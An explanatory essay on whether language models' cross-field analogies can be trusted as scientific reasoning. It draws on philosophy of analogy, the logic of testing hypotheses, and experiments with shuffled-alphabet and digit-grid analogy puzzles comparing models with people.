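# Can AI models' analogies between fields be trusted as scientific reasoning?

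## What a scientific analogy is and what it can establish

An analogy maps the parts and relations of one subject, the source, onto those of another, the target, and uses the match to infer something about the target. Scientists have reasoned this way for centuries. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. He knew that the rising sun lights mountain peaks on earth before the land around them, and concluded that the moon has mountains too. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce analogies between fields on request, and researchers have begun to use them to find scientific ideas. Whether to trust these analogies as scientific reasoning or treat them only as hints depends first on what any analogy can establish.

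In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had language models break a biomedical problem into its parts, look for a problem in a distant field with the same relations, and borrow a method from that field. In one example, a model matched a problem about electrical signals from the brain to one in seismology. Active spots in the brain correspond to the points underground where earthquakes start, brain tissue to the earth's crust and mantle, and electrical signals to seismic waves. The model listed three shared relations: sources inside a body send out waves, the waves weaken as they cross uneven material, and sensors outside pick up overlapping waves. On that basis, it proposed borrowing the double-difference earthquake location algorithm.

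The technique deals with a practical nuisance. Seismologists know only roughly how fast waves travel through the rock of a given region, and an error in that speed throws off the locations they compute. So they work with pairs of earthquakes. For earthquakes *i* and *j* recorded at the same station, the algorithm computes

(observed travel time of *i* − observed travel time of *j*) − (predicted travel time of *i* − predicted travel time of *j*)

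and shifts the estimated locations until these leftovers, over all pairs and stations, are as small as possible. If the two earthquakes lie close together, their waves reach the station along nearly the same path. The error due to the rock is then nearly the same for both, and the subtraction removes it.

This sounds like a sensible idea for brain research, but it is only an idea, not one of the four proposals that Shen and colleagues went on to implement. A neuroscientist deciding whether to spend months on it would want to know what, besides the neat match, could make it worth believing.

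### How an analogy carries an inference

Cognitive scientists usually describe the match in terms of structure mapping, the theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Her main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system. She starts by sorting what a person knows about the solar system. The sun and the planets are objects. "Yellow" is an attribute because it describes one object, the sun. "Revolves around", "is more massive than" and "is hotter than" are relations because they each connect two objects. A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when the sun's attraction of the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around the sun.

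A person who hears that the atom is like the solar system pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. They discard the objects' attributes, so they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They try to keep the relations between the objects but still discard some. They infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electrons but not that it is hotter, even though "more massive than" and "hotter than" have the same form.

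Gentner explains the difference by a preference for connected systems, which she calls systematicity. Distance, attraction, revolution and relative mass hang together. Weaken the attraction and the planet moves farther out; make the planet the heavier body and the sun will revolve around it. Newton's equations express the connection:

F = G·mₚ·mₛ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

Here F is the force between planet and sun, G the gravitational constant, R the distance, and m and a the mass and acceleration of each body. Replacing the two masses in the first expression with electric charges, and G with the corresponding electrical constant, gives equations of the same form for the electron and the nucleus. Temperature appears in neither version, so the equations give no reason to include "hotter than" in the analogy.

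To draw an inference, a person finds a relation in the source's connected system that the description of the target lacks, then copies it to the target and replaces the source's objects with the matching ones. Someone who knows that attraction keeps the planets in orbit around the sun, and has matched the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electron, will infer that attraction keeps the electron in orbit around the nucleus.

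That inference is much less secure than the mapping behind it. According to the physics of Rutherford's day, an orbiting charge should radiate its energy away and spiral into the nucleus almost at once, a problem planets do not have. In the 1920s, quantum mechanics replaced the idea of electron orbits altogether. The standard illustration of a well-connected analogy therefore leads to a false picture of the electron. This does not count against Gentner's theory, which describes how people interpret analogies. She wrote in a footnote that whether the resulting inferences are plausible "is a separate matter". Her later survey, *Analogy* (2025), lists the checks that have to follow: the inferences must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what people already know about the target, and must be relevant to the goal if there is one.

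Connectedness is an unreliable measure of how good an analogical argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives two counterexamples. In the first, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. The second argues that because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is cold, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the argument is better for ancient Mars, even though the match is worse.

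The earthquake proposal has a related weakness. A mapping can be no better than the descriptions it uses, and here a language model wrote both. One of its shared relations is that sources in both places send out propagating waves. Seismic waves take seconds to reach a station, but the electric fields of active brain tissue cross the head so quickly that physiologists treat them as reaching every electrode at the same instant. The borrowed method depends on travel time, and describing both signals as "waves" obscures this difference.

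### Which likenesses and differences matter

Philosophers of science took up the question of plausibility that Gentner set aside. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), divided any comparison into a positive analogy (the known likenesses), a negative analogy (the known differences) and a neutral analogy (features of the source not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target). Predictions come from the neutral analogy. The earthquake proposal divides roughly as follows.

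| | Earthquakes (source) | Brain signals (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Hidden sources inside, sensors outside | The same |
| Positive analogy | Uneven, poorly understood material in between | The same |
| Negative analogy | Waves arrive at different stations at different times | Fields reach all electrodes with no measurable delay |
| Negative analogy | Each earthquake usually leaves its own record | Many sources are active at once |
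| Neutral analogy | Subtracting records of neighbouring sources removes shared error | Unknown |

The table's rows show what Hesse called horizontal relations, the likenesses and differences between the two subjects. Its columns show vertical relations, which connect the features of a single subject and which she took to be causal in most cases. She used the example of arguing that since human beings live on the earth, they also live on the moon. In a passage quoted in the philosopher John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, she says the argument's strength depends partly on how extensive the likenesses are compared with the differences, and partly on whether the likenesses have a causal bearing on human life. If the things the moon lacks would tend to prevent people from living there, she calls the argument "weak or invalid".

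It is reasonable to look for a causal link, but Hesse's requirement for one is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Metal points attract the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve similarities to this attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still considers his argument plausible because of the correlation, and notes that a causal requirement would also exclude every analogy in mathematics. It also points out a difficulty with Hesse's rule that source and target must not differ in any essential property. Which properties are essential depends on what one wants to infer, so nobody can list them beforehand.

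Paul Bartha starts with the vertical relations. His *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) requires a good analogical argument to "articulate a clear relationship that is capable of generalization", as its abstract puts it. The source must therefore contain an explicit link between the known similarities and the inferred feature, whether that link is a cause, a proof, a function or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

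A small piece of geometry shows the conditions at work. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube, by analogy, have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? Counting what rectangles and boxes have in common is no help. Bartha would have us look at why the result holds for rectangles. One proof uses the fact that the product of two positive numbers *a* and *b* is never more than ((*a* + *b*)/2)², and equals it only when *a* = *b*. A fixed perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, so the square wins. The proof therefore needs an inequality between a product and an average, and that inequality has a version for three numbers. Apply it to the three different faces of a box, *ab*, *bc* and *ca*, and it gives

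(*abc*)² ≤ ((*ab* + *bc* + *ca*)/3)³

with equality only when all the sides are equal. The link carries over, and in this case the analogy ends in a proof.

The earthquake proposal does less well under the same procedure. The link in the source is clear: waves from neighbouring earthquakes share a path, so their travel times share an error that subtraction removes. But the argument needs travel times that differ measurably from sensor to sensor, and the brain's electric fields do not produce them. This disanalogy damages the argument, whereas the enormous difference in size between a skull and a planet does not. As stated, the proposal fails Bartha's second condition. Part of the idea may still be useful, because a neuroscientist could ask whether comparing the *strengths* of signals from neighbouring sources would cancel errors due to the skull's uncertain conductivity. That would be a new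 hypothesis, and it would need its own account of why the errors should cancel.

Norton doubts that any set of conditions, however refined, will separate good analogies from bad ones. Some of the failed analogies he lists looked excellent in their day. Eighteenth-century physicists saw heat spread from hot bodies to cold ones like a fluid, and concluded that it was conserved like one. The source had a causal link, and no one yet knew of a relevant difference. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat is not conserved, because heat and work convert into each other. Physicists also posited an ether to carry light because light resembled sound and water waves, but they abandoned the ether after relativity. Norton argues that we recognise these analogies as false because we now have independent knowledge of heat and light.

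His alternative is to look in each case for the fact that justifies the inference. Galileo's argument was good because light casts shadows in the same way on the moon as on the earth. The encyclopedia entry's objection is that this approach helps most where the common fact is already established. In a new comparison between distant fields, the common fact is usually what is in doubt. Bartha's conditions are more useful there, though they can screen out only differences that somebody already knows about.

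### Suggesting, supporting and confirming

In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing how synthetic compounds similar in chemical structure to morphine affected spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, a reaction researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

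The likeness to morphine suggested a hypothesis to Schaumann and gave him a reason to test it before any others he might have tried. The confirmation came from tests on animals and patients.

An analogy doesn't need to be justified before it is used to suggest ideas. None of the philosophers discussed here objects to this use, and any source of ideas will do if somebody checks them afterwards. But following an analogy can still waste researchers' time. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and spent years searching the lines of atomic spectra for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum mechanics later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

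Making a hypothesis plausible requires more, and Hesse and Bartha consider this the proper role of analogy. "Plausible" can mean that the hypothesis has gained some probability. Darwin used "probable" in this sense when he wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection likely "in some very slight degree". It can also mean that the hypothesis has passed an initial screening and merits investigation, without being given a numerical probability. Bartha defends analogy in this second, more modest sense. Hesse's claim is also modest. On Norton's reading, it is that an analogy can make one hypothesis more reasonable than another. For Norton, an analogical inference can be as strong as the fact that licenses it, which in Galileo's case was strong enough to support an estimate of the mountains' height. But the support then comes from the fact, and the resemblance only helped Galileo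 find it.

Confirmation is another matter. On the usual probabilistic account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, when

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K)

In an argument from analogy, the evidence E would be the similarities between source and target. Scientists usually knew these already, so they are part of the background knowledge K, and adding E doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis. Several defenders of the probabilistic account, including Wesley Salmon, reply that analogy matters earlier, by showing that a new hypothesis is serious enough to start with a probability worth updating. This preserves a role for analogy, but that role is still to make a hypothesis plausible.

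A few analogies rest on more than resemblance. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flow through a system of pipes because, within the limits of idealisation, equations of the same form govern both. Some philosophers also argue that new experiments on a laboratory stand-in can confirm claims about an inaccessible system, such as a black hole. In both cases, the support comes from a new measurement and independent grounds for thinking that the two systems behave alike, both of which an argument from resemblance alone lacks. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them in areas they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definitive.

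### Reasoning and recall in a language model

The points made so far apply to an analogy from any source. The source begins to matter when a scientist wants to trust an analogy somewhat before testing it, on the grounds that whatever produced it reasons well.

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on text that includes books, websites, scientific papers and computer code. The network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The resulting model follows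 instructions and can work through a problem at length before answering. Training stores facts and methods of reasoning in the same numbers, and the model expresses both as text.

The same analogy can therefore have two origins. The model may have represented the relations in each field and found that they match, or it may be rewording a comparison that some author already made. The second is plausible for the earthquake proposal, because locating brain activity and locating earthquakes are both inverse problems, in which one works back from outside measurements to a hidden source, and textbooks on inverse problems draw on both geophysics and medical imaging. The wording of the proposal is not enough to determine which origin it had. Asking the model doesn't resolve this either, because its explanation is also generated text.

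Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) write in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that, in the terms of cognitive science, making an analogy involves retrieving a source from memory and then mapping it onto the target. For a language model, the memory is chiefly its training text. People are bad at retrieval. Gentner's survey describes an experiment in which participants had to argue for a course of action in a situation that paralleled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them retrieved and used the film when the situation also resembled it superficially, but only 30% did when just the relations matched. A system trained on the literature of every field might well find sources that a specialist would miss, and if a researcher only wants a hint, it hardly matters whether the system found the source by reasoning or remembered it.

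Whether a model remembered an analogy or came up with it matters a good deal for trust. A remembered analogy may be sound, and someone may even have tested it. But a model's success with remembered analogies is poor evidence of how well it will do with one that no author has written about. Gentner therefore considers it a key question whether models that do well on analogy problems were simply finding the answers in their training data.

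## Three answers to whether models' analogies can be trusted

Researchers disagree about the answer to Gentner's question, and some think it matters less than it seems. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu think language models have acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Critics such as Melanie Mitchell, Martha Lewis, Damian Hodel and Jevin West think models rely on similarity to their training text, so success on familiar problems is a poor guide to success on new ones. An older answer, from the philosophy of science, is that trust in an idea comes from testing it, so nobody needs to know where the idea came from.

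### A general ability with weak supporting skills

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem. They had to fill a gap in a grid of digits, change one string of letters the way another had been changed, complete pairs of words, and choose which of two stories had the same causes and effects as a third. GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on most kinds of problem, but did clearly worse than people on the stories. The researchers had invented the digit grids for the study, so they were confident that the model had never seen that kind of problem. They concluded that it had a "very general capacity" to find and extend relational patterns.

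They also tested GPT-3 on a task closer to what scientists do. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People seldom think of this unaided, but often do after reading about a general who attacks a dictator's fortress by splitting up his army and sending the groups along different roads to avoid setting off mines. Similarly, GPT-3 on its own suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour, but after the story it proposed converging rays. It could also explain that the army corresponded to the rays and the dictator to the tumour. This suggests that GPT-3 can use an analogy to solve a problem, but psychologists have written about the general and the doctor together since 1980, so the story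 may simply have prompted the model to recall the answer that usually follows it.

A children's task gave a different result. After a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, GPT-3 had to work out how to move gumballs from one bowl to another that was out of reach, using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. It correctly listed the main correspondences between the story and the task, but then proposed procedures that made no mechanical sense. Webb and his colleagues concluded that the model could map one situation onto the other but knew too little about physical objects to use the mapping.

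Their defence of the general claim relies on separating these two abilities. The best-known evidence against them comes from letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these puzzles require a solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do poorly, and reported that GPT-4 performed about as well as people once it could write and run code to do the counting. The argument runs:

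1. Models solve many kinds of analogy problem without training aimed at them, including at least one kind written for the test.
2. Failing a problem is evidence against an ability only if the problem doesn't also demand some other skill that the solver lacks.
3. The failures that critics cite do demand another skill, and GPT-4 succeeded when it had a tool that supplied the skill.
4. The best explanation is a general ability to reason by analogy, which gaps in other skills sometimes hide.

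The second premise is hard to dispute. Psychologists routinely apply it to children and animals. If a child failed an analogy puzzle because the print was too small to read, nobody would conclude that the child was bad at analogies.

The third is only partly true. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wrote puzzles that match words to symbols. In one, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. To work out what goes with "human", the solver has to notice that the number of symbols gives the number of legs and that asterisks mark mammals. GPT-4 did about as well as students when it only had to choose the right symbol, and much worse when it also had to produce the right number of them, as one would expect from Webb's explanation. But in a related set of puzzles, GPT-4 and Anthropic's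 Claude 3 Opus also lost accuracy when the experimenters changed the order of the examples, while people did not. The models also did worse when unrelated words were placed beside the symbols, even though they could complete the same patterns without any words. No missing skill obviously explains either failure. Musker and colleagues suggest that such models may be competent at analogy but do it differently from people.

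Even if the argument succeeds, it covers less than a scientist needs. In most of these tests, the experimenter supplied the source, and a correct answer existed. A model that proposes a link between seismology and brain research has to find the source itself and know the target well enough to notice what would make the analogy invalid.

### Likeness to the training material

In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West object to Webb and his colleagues' reliance on the term "zero-shot", which means solving a kind of problem without any previous examples. They argue that anyone who claims this must show that neither the problems nor close variants of them were in the training text. Letter puzzles appear on many websites. Hodel and West acknowledge that this is almost impossible to prove, since few outsiders can search the training data, but say that the difficulty doesn't justify making the claim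 without proof.

They also question whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model. GPT-3 did worse on the problems that people find harder, and Webb and his colleagues thought this might reflect a similar way of reasoning. It might equally reflect the training text, since people publish fewer solutions to the kinds of problems they find difficult. Scoring above or below people also doesn't settle whether a model can reason by analogy, just as nobody infers that children can't because adults outscore them on analogy tests.

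Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested these doubts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by changing the material in analogy problems while keeping the relations the same. Less familiar material should hurt a solver that relies on resemblance to its training text, but not one that works from the relations. GPT models' accuracy fell sharply on several of these variants, while people's mostly held steady. Lewis and Mitchell allow that models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, but conclude that it is brittle, so a score on a standard test poorly predicts performance on anything else.

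They reject the counting explanation. To find the letter after *b* in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to understand "next" but doesn't need to know whether *b* is the sixth letter or the tenth. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter when they asked it directly. Webb and his colleagues' explanation is reasonable for the harder puzzles, which involve skipping letters, because GPT-4 could seldom tell how far apart two letters of the shuffled alphabet were. Neither side has shown that its explanation covers all the failures.

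A model can also reach the correct answer using the wrong rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve puzzles made of coloured squares and to state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to keep the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colours and chose among them by their code numbers, which were arbitrary. Its answer was right only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

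In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what he thinks models do as "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model can be right very often, and can even produce a sentence nobody has written before, by combining pieces that worked in similar cases.

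If that is correct, models would be most reliable about connections that specialists already know and least reliable about new ones, which would be the most useful to science.

Newer models have weakened the original evidence for this position. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of a set of shuffled-alphabet puzzles, although some other recent models did far worse. The claim that language models in general cannot cope with an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer credible. Critics can still argue that success on one kind of unfamiliar material does not guarantee success on another, especially since later models may have trained on the published puzzles.

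### Trust from the check

Both sides of that dispute assume that how a model arrives at an analogy affects how far to trust it. Many philosophers of science have denied this about people. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how a thinker comes to an idea, from the context of justification, which concerns the reasons for accepting it. He pointed to the difference between how someone finds a theorem and how they present it to others. Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in 1934, in the book later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He left the question of how people think of theories to psychology and used logic to describe how scientists test them, by deducing predictions and trying to refute them. Reichenbach believed that evidence could make a theory probable and Popper did not, but neither counted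 a theory's origins in its favor.

The psychologist Donald Campbell turned this division into a theory of how knowledge grows. In a 1960 paper, he argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. "Blind" means that the thinker produces ideas without knowing which will succeed. The process requires a way to produce varied ideas, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. A passage in *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, calls the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

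Dean Keith Simonton later tried to make the terms exact. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by the probability *p* that the thinker will produce it, its usefulness *u*, and the thinker's prior knowledge *v* of that usefulness. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, who apply Campbell's theory to language models, combine the three in a formula that comes from the same line of work:

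creativity = (1 − *p*) · *u* · (1 − *v*)

An idea that everybody knows will work has *v* = 1 and scores zero for creativity, however useful it is. By this definition, a highly creative idea is one that nobody could have known in advance would work. Asking only for analogies that already look trustworthy therefore means asking for less creative ones.

*Without Miracles* raises the worry that Campbell's theory may be true by definition, since a discovery that someone could fully foresee would not be a discovery. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2013) objects that expertise and strategy steer people towards some ideas, so the variation is biased from the start. Campbell's defenders reply, as in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, that the expectations guiding experts themselves come from earlier trial and error.

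That answer bears on language models because their training is also a long process of trial and error. Training keeps whatever helps to predict text or to solve problems with checkable answers, so it may give a model good instincts about which analogies sound plausible but not about which are true.

AI researchers adopted the same scheme early. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called their version "generate and test". Simon later worked on BACON, a program that looked for equations to fit numerical data and rediscovered the forms of some well-known scientific laws. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the scheme from this early work to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. Because experiments tested Adam's hypotheses, nobody had to judge whether its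 intuitions were good. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a similar attitude to language models. He told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than how they do it, although he also believes that they reason much as people would.

On this view, how someone thought of a claim usually has no bearing on whether it is true. A sound test gives the same result whether the idea came from an expert, a dream or a language model. So an analogy that passes should be trusted as far as the test justifies, and an untested one is at most worth considering.

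But tests take money and time. Xu and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments can take months. Suppose that each test takes three months and a laboratory can run only one at a time. If one proposed analogy in five is sound, the laboratory will wait fifteen months on average for a success; if one in fifty is, it will wait more than twelve years. Under those conditions, a laboratory has to care where its ideas come from.

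There is a further problem, which money alone does not solve. Most tests make mistakes. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are really sound, *s* the share of sound proposals that pass the test, and *f* the share of unsound ones that pass by accident. The probability that a proposal which passes is sound is

*h* · *s* / (*h* · *s* + (1 − *h*) · *f*)

A fairly good test might have *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. If 30% of a model's proposals are sound, a proposal that passes has an 89% chance of being sound. If only 1% are, the chance is 15%. The quality of the source therefore affects how much to trust a proposal even after it passes, unless the test is close to conclusive, as a valid mathematical proof is.

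Defenders can reply that a quick preliminary test should come before the full one. Xu and colleagues do this with a model trained on earlier test results to discard weak proposals. But sorting ideas before testing them is a third activity that Reichenbach's two contexts leave out. The philosopher Larry Laudan called it the context of pursuit in 1977, and Bartha places analogical arguments there. The reasons behind an idea matter again at this stage because the idea has not yet been tested.

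### Where the answers part

The positions differ on five questions. None of the researchers has answered all five, so the table extends some of their arguments to cases they did not discuss.

| | General ability | Likeness to training text | Trust from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models follow relations when the material is unfamiliar? | Yes, if they have the other skills the task needs | Less and less as familiarity falls | It matters only for deciding what to test |
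| Can models tell a shared mechanism from a shared pattern? | Often, where they know the target well | Seldom, if existing texts describe both subjects in the same words | Test the target to find out |
| How often do proposals survive testing? | Nearly as often for new connections as for known ones | Much less often for new connections | Possibly rarely, which is tolerable if tests are cheap |
| Can anyone pick the good ones early? | Yes, partly by examining the model's reasons | Not by how convincing the reasons sound | Yes, if earlier test results provide a guide |
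| What if no check exists? | Give the analogy some weight | Treat it as a hint | Treat it as a hint until someone devises a check |

Two subjects share a mechanism when corresponding causes produce their behaviour, so that intervening in one has the same kind of effect as the corresponding intervention in the other. But two subjects can also show the same pattern for different reasons. Heat and fluids did, and physicists wrongly inferred from the similarity that heat is conserved. A model could follow the relations correctly in every letter puzzle and still make this mistake, because the puzzles don't involve causes.

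On several of the other questions, people could disagree in theory but act the same way in practice. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, is useful even though nobody knows what associations it relies on. When a result is easy to verify, she and Bubeck could both verify it. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, whether or not anyone can check their answers. For a claim about a system that nobody has built yet, how the model reached its analogy may be the only evidence.

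## Whether models keep to the relations when familiar material is changed

A correct answer to an analogy puzzle doesn't show whether a model worked from the relations or from its memory of similar puzzles. To tell these apart, experimenters change the familiar material in a puzzle but keep its rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. One of their examples is arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is 12. Adapting to the new base requires understanding addition rather than just remembering sums in base 10. GPT-4 and the three other models they tested beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the ordinary versions. The models seemed to have some general skill but also to use methods that worked only under the usual conditions.

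In the dispute over analogy, the altered material has mostly been the alphabet.

### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began when Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on grids of digits. A simple grid has the rows 2 3 4 and 3 4 5, followed by 4 5 and a gap to fill. Harder ones combine several rules, or build one column out of the digits in the other two. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of grid, whether it had to produce the answer or choose it from a list, although the best student got every grid right.

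GPT-3 also beat the average of 57 students on the letter puzzles, mostly because of its lead on the simplest ones. It did worse when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the puzzle as a full sentence, though it stayed within the students' range. It did about as well as people or better on three of four existing collections of word-pair analogies, and slightly worse on the fourth. The collections included questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test.

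GPT-3 did worst on the stories, the task closest to a scientific analogy because it involved causes and subjects that differed on the surface. Both candidate stories contained the same kinds of events as the original, so only the causes distinguished them. GPT-3 usually chose correctly when all the stories had similar characters and objects. When these differed, its preference for the right story was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so it could have been guessing. Of 54 students, 15 made no mistakes. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in an early trial.

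### One puzzle in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified world in which to study how people make analogies. A typical one reads:

a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

Here is the same puzzle in a reordered alphabet, which the solver sees along with the question:

Letters 1 to 13: x y l k w b f z t n j r q

Letters 14 to 26: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

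b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ?

| Step | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Find what changed in the source | The last letter, d, became e | The last letter, t, became n |
| Find how the old and new letters are related | e comes right after d | n comes right after t in the list |
| Find the matching letter in the target | l | c |
| Apply the same relation | m comes right after l | s comes right after c in the list |
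| Answer | i j k m | p d i s |

The same rule takes more work to apply in the reordered alphabet. Anyone who knows the ordinary alphabet knows that e follows d without looking it up. With the reordered one, the solver has to check the list to see which letter comes next and ignore the strong habit of expecting d after c.

A person can do this by running a finger along the list or by numbering the letters. With numbers, b f z t is 6 7 8 9 and b f z n is 6 7 8 10, so the last number goes up by one. The target, p d i c, is 21 22 23 24, and letter 25 is s, so the answer is p d i s. Numbering the letters requires exact counting, but a person can solve the problem without it.

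Counting is harder to avoid when the change skips a letter, as in this puzzle:

q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ?

In the list, m comes two places after v, with g between them. The solver must notice the gap, pass over z, and answer k w b t. Researchers call this an interval of 2, and the earlier kind an interval of 1. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the models' trouble came from counting.

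### Reordered letters

Hodel and West made the alphabet above by shuffling the ordinary one at random, then gave GPT-3 puzzles that combined it with an interval of 2. There were six types of puzzle: extending a sequence, replacing its last letter with a later one, replacing its first letter with an earlier one, removing a repeated letter, repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and sorting. GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the types. It did about as well as on the original puzzles only at removing repeats and sorting, which never require finding a new letter. The 121 University of Washington students who tried the same puzzles did about as well on them as on the ordinary ones.

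The difference was striking, but the puzzles changed both the alphabet and the interval, and GPT-3 had also lost accuracy when only the interval changed. Hodel and West's check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet was also lenient. They gave it puzzles with the shuffled alphabet and an interval of 1, and counted accuracy of at least 30% of the original level as a sign that it could process them.

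The human result was also less solid than it looked. Webb, the GPT-3 study's first author, had predicted that people would find the altered puzzles harder, and these students didn't. But when Webb and colleagues later gave the same kinds of puzzles to people recruited online, they did significantly worse at an interval of 2 than at an interval of 1. The Washington students had seen an extra worked example in the new alphabet and were earning course credit, and either could have helped them. Whether people cope where models fail therefore depends partly on which people take the test and how well they have been prepared.

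In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the interval at 1 and varied only the alphabet. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more from symbols that aren't letters. Across these and the ordinary alphabet, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters were moved and much worse still when symbols replaced the letters.

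Their comprehension check was also stricter. GPT-4 nearly always named the next letter, and it named the previous one at least 93% of the time even when the letters were in a different order, so it could read the list.

The researchers then sorted a sample of the mistakes. Some followed a real rule, but not the one most people would choose. For example, someone who sees a b c d become a b c e might answer i j k e for the second string, having replaced the last letter with e. People's mistakes followed such alternative rules more often (39%) than GPT-4's (22%) or GPT-3's (6%). The models more often gave answers like i j k q, which resembled the target but fitted no rule that the researchers could find.

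People stayed ahead as the puzzles became more complex, but their lead shrank. In a larger version of the study, Lewis and Mitchell added complications such as doubling every letter of the target or reversing its order. With one complication, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%. With three, they averaged 26% and 20%. People also did much worse when a puzzle combined one complication with a symbol alphabet, so their performance held steady with unfamiliar material only on easy puzzles.

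### Grids with the gap moved, and stories retold

In the larger study, Lewis and Mitchell also returned to the digit grids, on which GPT-3 had done well. The gap had always been in the bottom right corner. They moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. Neither change affects the rules. About 300 people took part.

| Average accuracy | Original grids | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
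|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Moving the gap lowered the models' scores by about 33 percentage points but didn't lower people's. GPT-4 could point out the gap correctly in all nine positions, so it hadn't misunderstood the layout, and finding a missing number in the middle of a grid takes no more counting than finding one at the end. One possible reason for the drop is that developers train models to predict what comes next in a text. A number in the last position comes next, but filling a gap in the middle also requires using the numbers after it. Whatever the cause, the high scores on the original grids had depended on something besides the rules.

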